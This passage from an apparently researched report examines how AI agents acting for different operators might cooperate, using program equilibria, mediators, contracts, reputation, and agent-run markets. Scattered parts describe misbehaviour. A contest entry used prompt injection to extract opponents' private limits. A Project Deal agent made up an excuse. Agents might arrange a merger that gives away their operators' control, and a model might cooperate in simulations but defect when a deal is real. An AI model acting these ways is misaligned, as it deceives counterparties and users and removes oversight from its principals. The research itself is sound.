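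A program that defects only occasionally is a slightly harder case. Each time A's program defects against a cooperator, it gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). But if it defects slightly more often, B's program also defects more often, by (1 − e) times as much, and A loses 3 points each time that happens. Occasional defection therefore gains A nothing only if 3 × (1 − e) is at least 2, which means that e can be at most one third. With a much smaller e, a cheating program gains less, but the simulations take longer. At e = 0.01, an unconditional defector gets only 1.04 points on average, and two honest programs need about 100 levels of simulation on average.

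This design is much less fragile than exact matching. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that the program also cooperates with proof-based programs like FairBot, so the two firms don't have to choose the same method. But the design works badly with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if a program has two opponents to simulate, each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. With e at 0.05 that is 1.9, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

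### Disclosing a secret on conditions

In all these games the players know each other's payoffs. Fearon traced many conflicts to private information, and a player that proves what it knows can expose itself to attack. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. It also has a weak point, which could be in either of two places. Inspectors from country 1 could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also learn where the weak point is, so country 2 keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it demands more than a country with a strong army would accept, and the two go to war whenever the army is strong.

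DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let each player submit a binding rule that can depend on the other players' rules. The rule determines what the player does and who learns its secret. Country 2's rule could be to reveal everything only if country 1's rule commits it to accept a split based on the army's true strength and not to exploit the weak point. If country 1 submits any other rule, country 2 reveals nothing and responds in the way that limits country 1's payoff most.

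Under their theorem, rules of this kind make any achievable outcome an equilibrium if it gives every player, whatever its secret, at least what it could expect if the others joined in punishing it. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. So the two countries always have an agreement available that avoids the waste of war and that neither would gain by abandoning. The theorem does not guarantee that they will find such an agreement or both aim for the same one.

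It also assumes a lot. Players can withhold their secrets but cannot fake them. The rules are binding and can respond to one another. Everyone starts with the same estimates of how likely each possible secret is and can see a trustworthy source of random numbers.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that implements such rules, although a player who cheats could gain slightly. It builds on Oesterheld's design and uses the shared random numbers to make all the programs stop simulating at the same time. With more than two players, the number of simulations still grows exponentially, but the process always ends. They acknowledge that their results require a combination of transparency and ability to commit that no current AI system or human institution has.

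### From short programs to neural networks

FairBot's decision rule fits on a few lines. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "cooperate if the other side does". Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. An agent's behaviour also depends on the operator's instructions, the tools the operator provides and the agent's record of earlier dealings, any of which can change after an inspection.

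Simulation looks more promising, because a firm can run a model without understanding it. But it works only if the model can't tell a simulation from a real deal. Otherwise, the model could cooperate in every simulation and defect when the deal was real. For this reason, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs never learn how deep in the chain of simulations they are. It would be harder to hide a simulation from a language model, which might notice that a website is fake or that no payment ever arrives.

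Operators also have good reasons to guard their models. A rival with a copy of a firm's agent could run thousands of practice negotiations to find the lowest price it will accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a player that shares its code may also reveal its private information. They suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy apart from its secrets, but there is no obvious way to separate the two in a neural network. Some developers do publish their models' weights, but the operator's private instructions stay hidden even then, and the other side needs to see those most.

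Even if an operator's disclosure is complete and looks honest, the copy it shows may not be the one it deploys. Remote attestation, a cryptographic check that a distant computer is running particular software, could help confirm that the two match, but knowing which network is running is not the same as knowing what it will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a more realistic model in which each program has only a belief about its opponent's code instead of the code itself.

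It is more practical for the operator to keep the model secret and publish a short program that makes the final decision. Oesterheld told Filan that a charity, for example, could show others the code it uses to manage its donations. A delivery firm could publish a script that releases traffic data only to a firm running a matching script. The firm's language model could write the script but could not override it. This works for decisions that a short program can make from facts it can check, but the program may not be able to check the quality of the data it receives.

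### Language models reading each other's strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategies written as code. They collected 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its score fell only to 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that use randomness, as Oesterheld's does. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than these 2025 ones.

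Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play for them. Each agent wrote ten programs, and before writing each new one it could read its opponent's previous one. Agents told to deceive when useful did not do much better than their opponents, but visible code did not reliably produce cooperation either. The researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent multiply. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could come to dominate. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both.

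It is hard to say how much the visible code contributed to cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game and relied more on past behaviour afterwards. Each game also had ten rounds, so the threat of retaliation could explain much of the cooperation.

Glass used strategies written as short documents in plain English instead of code. In each round, one strategy controlled a sum of money and could either share it equally or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the strategy in control would do. Of nine strategies, the best shared only with those that would share in return. "Always take" came last and "always share" second to last. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each agreed with at least 96 per cent of the 81 decisions.

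When two strategies both follow the rule "share if the other would share with me", the text is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Resolving this circularity for FairBot required Löb's theorem. Glass's judge chose sharing, and Glass attributes this to the judge rather than to the strategies. The payoffs also favoured generosity, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. Most importantly, the judge applied every document as written, so no player could publish a friendly document and then act on a different one, a risk that a company dealing with a rival's agent does face.

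### Cooperation because the other side is similar

Two agents built on the same model might be able to cooperate without inspecting each other. If they nearly always make the same choice, each can reason that if it cooperates, the other probably will too. This reasoning is controversial. It is sound under evidential decision theory, where an agent's own choice counts as evidence about what similar agents will do. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, and since one agent's choice has no effect on the other's, an agent should defect even against a perfect copy.

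*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the evidential version. Suppose both delivery firms' agents are set to cooperate, and that if A's agent switches to defecting, B's will switch too with probability b. By switching, A gets an average of 1 × b + 5 × (1 − b) = 5 − 4b. This is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating when b is above one half, so agents that reason this way can cooperate without being identical.

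The researchers then told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with most of the change at scores of 60 to 80 per cent or a little below. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each model made only ten decisions at each score.

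Most of the models' written reasoning was about their own payoff, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to benefit, not out of kindness. This might make the effect last as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

The models barely checked whether a score meant anything. In one test, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that such scores were noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

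Models also overestimated how similar they were to other models. The researchers showed them another model's answers and reasoning on a set of questions and asked them to rate the similarity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' ratings were far higher than the rate at which their answers agreed. When they played using similarity scores based on actual agreement, they defected almost every time and achieved about 2 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. When they used their own ratings, they achieved about 62 per cent.

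Those mistakes made the players better off in the experiment because both sides made them. They would be dangerous against a rival, whose operator could supply a high score, true or not, and have its own agent defect. For now, a similarity score from the other side deserves about as much trust as its promise to cooperate. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* calls for tests of how well such methods hold up against manipulated inputs.

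### A jointly built successor

Clifton's idea that AI systems could carry out a treaty by building a new system together goes further than any of this. The rivals would no longer need to predict each other, because they would hand their resources to a single successor. In the simplest version, the successor chooses whatever maximises

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

Here U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome serves A's and B's goals, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's goals. As long as both sides' goals have some weight, the successor never passes up an outcome that is better for one side and no worse for the other, because that outcome would have a higher U.

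The rivals could set w by looking at what each would get without a merger. Suppose they have 100 points' worth of computing time between them, and U_A and U_B are the natural logarithms of their shares, so each benefits less from extra time the more it already has. The successor then gives A 100 × w points. If A would get 45 points and B 25 without the merger, both gain from any w between 0.45 and 0.75. An equal split of the 30 points the merger saves gives w = 0.6. John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives about 0.61.

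These results depend on how each side values additional computing time. If each side valued every point equally, a successor with w = 0.6 would give A all 100 points, because each point adds 0.6 to U if A gets it and only 0.4 if B does. B would get nothing from an agreement that sounded like a compromise. The rivals could prevent this by guaranteeing each side a minimum, but their agreement would then have to include more than the formula.

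The two sides must also agree on units for the weight to have meaning. If A multiplies its goal by three, its preferences stay the same, but in the logarithmic example its share rises from 60 points to about 82. Each side would have reason to overstate how much it cares, and no one can yet check by reading a neural network's goals from its parameters. If the two sides disagree about the future and each is confident in its own forecast, both would also prefer a weight that later shifts towards whoever turns out to be right over a fixed one.

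Building the successor would be harder still. Developers cannot reliably train a neural network to pursue an exact formula, and each side would have to make sure that the other had not planted a hidden preference in the new system. The handover is also risky, because whichever side gives up its resources first is vulnerable until the other does the same. The gunslingers had the same problem, and the successor can't solve it because it isn't in charge yet.

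The operators might not want a merger even if it worked. An operator can correct its own agent or shut it down, but a joint successor could not take instructions from either operator alone and remain neutral between them. If the agents arranged the merger themselves, they would give away control that belonged to their principals. The Go and TypeScript agents gave up their users' projects in a similar way, but a merger might be irreversible. The successor would also have no reason to give weight to anyone whose interests appear in neither U_A nor U_B.

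## Which arrangements make cooperation pay for self-interested agents?

Operators can rarely inspect a rival's agent well enough to predict what it will do. Another approach is to change the situation the agents meet in, without changing the agents, so that a self-interested agent does best by cooperating. This particularly suits open marketplaces because, as Tewolde points out, operators can train or instruct their own agents to be considerate, but a platform can't assume that all of them have done so.

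*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four such arrangements: repeated dealings, reputation, mediation, and contracts that attach payments to actions. People use all four. A supplier gives good service to keep a customer, buyers check a seller's ratings, drivers let a navigation system choose their route, and flatmates agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the cleaner.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

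Suppose the two delivery firms swap traffic data every day, and after each day there is an 80 per cent chance that they will deal again. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on it always defects. If A's agent keeps cooperating, it gets 3 points a day for an average of five days, or 15 in total. If it defects on the first day, it gets 5 that day and 1 on each of the four later days it can expect, or 9 in total. More generally, if δ is the chance of another day, cooperating pays when

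3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least one half. The agents must not know which day will be the last, or cooperation can unravel as it did in Chupilkin's ten-round games.

Reputation extends this to agents that never meet twice. Each agent sees its new partner's record and cooperates only if the record is good. If A's agent cheats one firm, the next firms defect against it, so its payoffs are the same as in repeated dealings with one partner.

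It is hard to decide what counts as a good record. Suppose A's agent meets a known cheat and defects, as it should. Its next partner sees the defection on A's record and may punish A for it if it doesn't know the victim was a cheat. One solution is to mark an agent down only for defecting against a partner in good standing. But to apply that rule, an agent has to know the records of its partner's past partners, of their past partners, and so on.

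### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that agents can authorize to act for them, and its action depends on which agents have done so. The delivery firms could use a mediator with a published rule. If both agents delegate, it cooperates on behalf of both, and if only one delegates, it defects on behalf of that agent.

If B's agent delegates to the mediator, A's agent gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself, because the mediator then defects on B's behalf. If B's agent doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on A's behalf, as A's agent would have done itself. So delegating is never worse for A's agent than acting alone, and it is better when B's agent delegates.

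The details of the rule matter because a mediator that cooperated even when only one firm delegated would let the other firm take 5 points and leave the delegator with 0.

### Contracts that attach payments to actions

A contract can change the payoffs. Suppose the firms agree that an agent that defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points, and that neither agent owes anything if both defect. A lone defector then gets 5 − 3 = 2, and its partner gets 0 + 3 = 3.

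| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A gets 3 by cooperating, whatever B does. If A defects, it gets 2 when B cooperates and 1 when B defects, so cooperating is better in both cases. Any payment above 2 would work, as with the deposit in escrow, but here the money goes to the cheated firm.

A contract can encourage cooperation by transferring rewards between agents, without requiring them to cooperate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* favours such contracts because required behaviour can be harder to specify or enforce. Someone still has to establish who defected and collect the transfer from the defector. How to do that when an agent is unwilling is a separate problem.

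Both sides also have to sign the contract. According to Tewolde and colleagues, economists have shown that payments that each player promises on its own do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The contract must also be cheap enough to arrange. Each firm gets 3 points under it instead of 1, so neither would pay more than 2 points in legal fees. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) found in an evolutionary model that compensation agreements support substantial cooperation as long as the cost of arranging them stays within certain limits.

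It also matters when proposers pay the cost of arranging an agreement. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* distinguishes proposers who pay only if the other side accepts from those who pay in advance and lose the money if it refuses. AI agents are probably closer to the first case, because they can ask each other for almost nothing whether they would accept, before anyone pays a lawyer.

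### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the four arrangements can sustain any outcome, such as mutual cooperation, that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the game, such as mutual defection. For repeated dealings and reputation, the result requires that another round be likely enough.

"Sustain" here means that following the plan is each player's best choice at every point, even after somebody has cheated, so the threats behind it are credible. For reputation, this strong version requires agents to see the records of their current partner's past partners. If they see only their current partner's own record, the theorem gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats nobody would want to carry out.

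Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every arrangement, so the theorem doesn't show that agents will cooperate. For example, an agent that expects its partner to reject the contract and defect gains nothing by signing.

### What six language models did

Tewolde and colleagues had six models play five games against one another, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

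Four of the games were social dilemmas, in which self-interest leads everyone to a worse result:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of the delivery firms' 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- A public goods game, in which three players can pay into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally. A player who puts in 1 point gets only half a point of it back.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
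- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers reported the fifth game, the stag hunt, separately. In that game, cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, and the players only need to coordinate on it.

In the repeated games, the models were told there was an 80 per cent chance of another round and were shown the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The winning proposal applied to everyone, though each model could still decline to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

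The table shows average scores over the four social dilemmas from Tewolde and colleagues, who scaled the scores so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models spread.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated dealings | 0.587 | 0.992 |
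| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | not measured |
| Reputation (past partners' records too) | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time when no arrangement was in place. When there was one, the models cooperated mainly out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they most often cited their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do.

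Contracts and mediation benefited because a group needed only one good design. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. Mediation scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a mediator that would have served them well.

Contracts also moved points between models, so a high average for the group can hide a low score for one operator. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged only 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

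The ranking also depends on the game. It was almost exactly reversed in the stag hunt, where reputation based on the partner's own record came first with 4.96 points out of 5, and contracts came last among the arrangements with 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen did particularly badly with contracts in that game. When agents only need to expect cooperation from each other, adding a payment scheme may give weaker models another way to make mistakes.

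*why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* criticises games like these, arguing that models have probably been trained on the classic ones and that small changes in wording can alter what they do. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but in one published example Gemini still identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. The results are better evidence of how models handle clearly stated incentives than of what they would do in a negotiation where nobody has written down the payoffs.

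### When successful agents spread

Operators will tend to drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn a lot. Without any arrangement, this rewards defectors. To see whether the arrangements change that, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the shares change over 1,000 steps. At each step, a model's share grew according to how much it earned against the current mix:

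new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff)

If one model earns one point more than another, its share relative to the other's grows by about 10.5 per cent at each step. Even a steady lead of 0.05 points would multiply that relative share by almost 150 over the whole simulation.

With no arrangement, GPT-4o died out because the other models exploited it, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repeated dealings, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 0.99. Repeated dealings, which need no third party or binding promise, did nearly as well as the other two.

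A model's early success did not always last, because its earnings depended on the other models. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen fell from the second-highest earnings at the start to the second-lowest at the end.

These results are encouraging, but the simulation was quite an easy test. The models' shares of the population changed, but their behaviour did not, and no operator entered a new agent built to exploit the survivors. Some of the improvement came from removing GPT-4o and Qwen, which had handled the arrangements badly. The simulation also started with models that were willing to cooperate under the right conditions. Selection could not have improved a population of agents that always reject contracts and defect.

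### Why a fuller record did worse

In the experiment, giving agents information about their partner's past partners lowered the score from 0.321 to 0.227. In theory it should have helped, because agents could then tell a cheat from an agent that had punished one. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate, but agents have to interpret a history. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of their decisions, far more than under any other arrangement.

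Much of the harm to cooperation came in the first round, before any agent had a record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected between 50 and 100 per cent of the time in that round, so their records started badly. Agents also gained little from a good record, because models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

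Letting agents see more past rounds can reduce cooperation, even when the same agents keep meeting. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6 per cent when it saw eighty. When the researchers replaced the history with an equally long record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. The decline therefore came from what the history contained, since old defections stayed in view and agents kept reacting to them.

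In the other ten combinations in that study, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more regardless of how much history the models were given. The models were also fairly small, and more capable ones may handle long records better.

The agents in *CoopEval* also had no agreed way to judge a record. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of reputation that supplies judgements as well as facts. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about its partner in one of five tones. In a game where agents took turns choosing whether to give up some of their own payoff to help a stranger, four reasoning models never cooperated without these messages, but cooperated between 69 and 100 per cent of the time with them.

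Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and did not say which meant "good". Several models still did worse than with full messages even when told what the digits meant. The full messages also worked fairly well when some agents lied. Two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest usually ended up with less than the honest agents.

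The scores in the two studies aren't comparable because the games differ. But the contrast in results supports Tewolde's own warning that *CoopEval* compared particular implementations, and that other implementations could produce a different ranking. Reputation might have scored higher with a shared standard for judging records, and contracts might have scored lower without a vote to choose a single draft.

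Cooperation is even harder to sustain in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found that under every stable reputation rule for groups, agents help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and refuse otherwise, so one member with a bad reputation can deprive the whole group of help. The study also found that current language models judge reputation too leniently, which would let an agent that deserves a bad reputation keep a good one.

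### Agents that operators can copy, rename or shut down

A bad record is no punishment for an agent that can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. If everyone trusts newcomers, an agent can defect, register under a new name and defect again. With the delivery firms' payoffs, it would get 5 points each time while honest agents got 3.

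Treating newcomers badly at first can deter agents from cheating and then returning under a new name. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate in its first deal while an established agent defects against it, so the newcomer gets 0 points. An established agent that cheats gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), but under its new name it gets 0 instead of 3 in the next deal. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a next deal, it loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on average, which is more than the 2 it gained.

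Honest newcomers are distrusted at first too. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population achieves much more cooperation than this one. An entry fee would let newcomers be trusted at once, but it would shut out those who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick preferred identifiers that each person could obtain only once for a given marketplace. These could hide a person's real name while preventing them from escaping a bad record.

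For AI agents, such an identifier would have to belong to the operator. An operator can quickly start a thousand copies of an agent, let some of them cheat, and keep the others' records clean. It can also replace the model behind a trusted name, so that the record describes a system that no longer exists. If every agent's conduct counts towards its operator's record, neither tactic works for long, though a company could still set up subsidiaries to get new identifiers.

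Shutdown causes a similar problem. An agent that will shut down when its task ends knows which deal is its last and has no future deals to lose by behaving badly in it. Its operator will usually remain in business, so the prospect of future deals can still support cooperation if the agent acts in the operator's long-term interest and the other side knows who operates it.

Contracts need less history, but someone must be able to pay what an agent owes. If an agent has no money of its own and its operator deletes it while it owes 3 points, the cheated firm gets nothing. The operator has to be liable for the debt or put the money in escrow before the deal. Votes like those in *CoopEval* would also need to be limited to one per operator. Otherwise a firm could enter fifty copies of its agent and approve only the contract that suited it.

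### Who would run the mediator?

In the experiment, the mediator was a short rule that the researchers' software carried out faithfully. Real operators would need someone to run the mediator. A marketplace that both firms already use is the obvious candidate, since it can see who has delegated and act for both. But a marketplace that also sells its own goods could favour its own agents. An industry body or an independent company would have less reason to cheat, but would first have to gain the firms' trust.

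The rule can be short enough for both firms to read, and remote attestation could confirm that the mediator's computer is running it. The firms would then need to trust the mediator less, because it would have no discretion to abuse.

The mediator must also control the actions that agents delegate to it. This is easy on a shared computer where the mediator schedules the jobs itself. It is much harder with traffic data, because a firm could delegate and then give the mediator worthless data to pass on. To prevent this, the mediator would need a direct connection to both firms' data, which would make it an attractive target for hackers and give it a view of both businesses that neither firm has.

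A mediator with no competitors could also charge high fees. Each firm gets 3 points with the mediator and 1 without it, so each would still sign up for a fee of almost 2 points.

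## What happens when AI agents trade on behalf of different owners?

Tewolde and colleagues' experiments gave every model the payoffs for each choice. In ordinary trade, by contrast, a seller knows the lowest price it would take and a buyer knows the highest price it would pay, but neither knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to hide its own. This is Fearon's problem of private information on a small scale, though here failure to agree usually means a lost sale rather than a fight.

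Companies already let AI agents make binding deals. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Maersk, Vodafone and Walmart use them to negotiate with more suppliers than a human team could handle. Few deals with an agent on each side have been announced so far (the Russian-Indian deal that Осипов reported is one), so most of the evidence about trade between agents comes from experiments.

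### A market where only agents could haggle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the office messaging system. They could not consult the employees once trading had begun.

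The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. Most of them said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

The agents had little information about the people they represented, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another agent, while discussing a day out with an employee's dog, made up an excuse for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

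In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. After a five-minute chat, each agent predicted how its owner would rank ten books. The agents put 61 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

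### The price of a weaker model

Project Deal ran four markets at the same time, with the same people and goods. Only one determined who actually got what. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

Across the markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item when different models handled it. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. The average price was about $20, so the gap was 13 per cent for sellers and 12 per cent for buyers. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

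The employees barely noticed the difference between the models' deals. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

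Some of this indifference may be reasonable, since a person may care more about getting a bike than about saving $3 on it. But these employees saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas a customer in a real market sees one price and has no way to learn what a better agent would have paid.

Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, what they sold for or what the employees paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. In Project Swap, Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again made more difference than the instructions.

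The gap may be smaller in other markets. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more in retail negotiations than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched. For someone whose agent spends $10,000 a year, that is about $200, compared with about $1,200 at Project Deal's 12 per cent.

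All of Project Deal's agents came from one company, so the results don't show how models from rival developers would treat each other. The traders were also colleagues swapping household goods, and at least one asked for an agent that wouldn't haggle much because they cared more about being thought nice. A business might train an agent to beat the models its customers use, which could make the gap much wider.

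### What good bargaining agents do

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues compared models more directly by having five leading models negotiate with one another 15,000 times, each sometimes buying and sometimes selling. The buyer had a private limit b, the most it would pay, and the seller had a private limit s, the least it would accept. A sale at price p gains the buyer b − p and the seller p − s, so together they gain b − s whatever the price. If b is lower than s, no price suits both and they should walk away.

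The most successful model opened with prices far above its costs and then lowered them gradually. It won the largest share of the gains, but it also closed the most deals. To see how a seller can do both, suppose a seller will accept no less than $40, half of all buyers would pay up to $100, and the other half would pay up to $60.

- At a fixed price of $60, the seller sells to everyone and gains $20 each time.
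- At a fixed price of $95, it sells only to the keener half. It gains $55 from each of them, or $27.50 on average over all buyers.
- If it asks for $95 and drops to $60 when a buyer refuses, it gains $55 from keen buyers and $20 from the rest. That averages $37.50, and every sale goes through.

The third plan fails if keen buyers refuse $95 and wait for the drop, so buyers benefit from patience too. A buyer can also use the seller's method in reverse, opening low and rising slowly. Bergemann and colleagues found that, when buying, the most accommodating model, which conceded quickly, kept the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals.

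Some models also accepted prices beyond their own limits, or made a deal when none could benefit both sides. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount from the usual $1,000 and bought the phone for $900.

Even perfect negotiators would miss some worthwhile sales when each side's price limit is private and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that no bargaining rules can then guarantee every worthwhile sale unless someone takes part at an expected loss or an outsider subsidises the trade. A seller that reveals a low limit gets a lower price, so it has a reason to overstate the limit, sometimes by so much that the buyer leaves.

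Patience helped in the Yale experiment partly because a late deal was worth as much as an early one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested agents in simulated supply-chain negotiations where delay reduced the value of a deal. The agents closed 98.9 per cent of deals and obtained 95.4 per cent of the possible value before losses from delay. But they took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational agents would have taken 1.25. After losses from delay, they kept 66.2 per cent of the value, compared with 96.4 per cent for the rational agents. An agent that negotiates well when there is no hurry could therefore be a poor choice for buying perishable goods.

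*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then met in over 180,000 negotiations. According to PYMNTS, warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent whose instructions put winning above fairness. This is compatible with the Yale results, because an agent can be friendly while asking for a high price. One successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport first and then used what it had learned to claim a larger share.

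Instructions appear to have mattered more in this contest than in Project Deal. The contestants wrote theirs to win and often specified a method, while Anthropic's employees mostly described a style. For example, the overall winner reasoned through its preparation before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

Another successful entry tricked opposing agents into revealing their private positions by hiding instructions in its messages, a technique called prompt injection. This is especially damaging in a negotiation because a seller's agent that learns the buyer would pay up to $100 can hold out for $99, however good the buyer's model is at haggling.

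Developers can also train agents to bargain differently. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate sample negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. They then rewarded the models for results against a fixed opponent. The number of deals rose again, but the models lost some of the share they had gained. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly refusing a deal and accepting a bad one. A company that rewards its shopping agent for completed purchases could make the same mistake and leave its customers with worse deals.

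### Trading promises on a coloured board

In many business deals, one side has to deliver first and trust the other to pay later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* studies this situation with a board game called CT-Bench.

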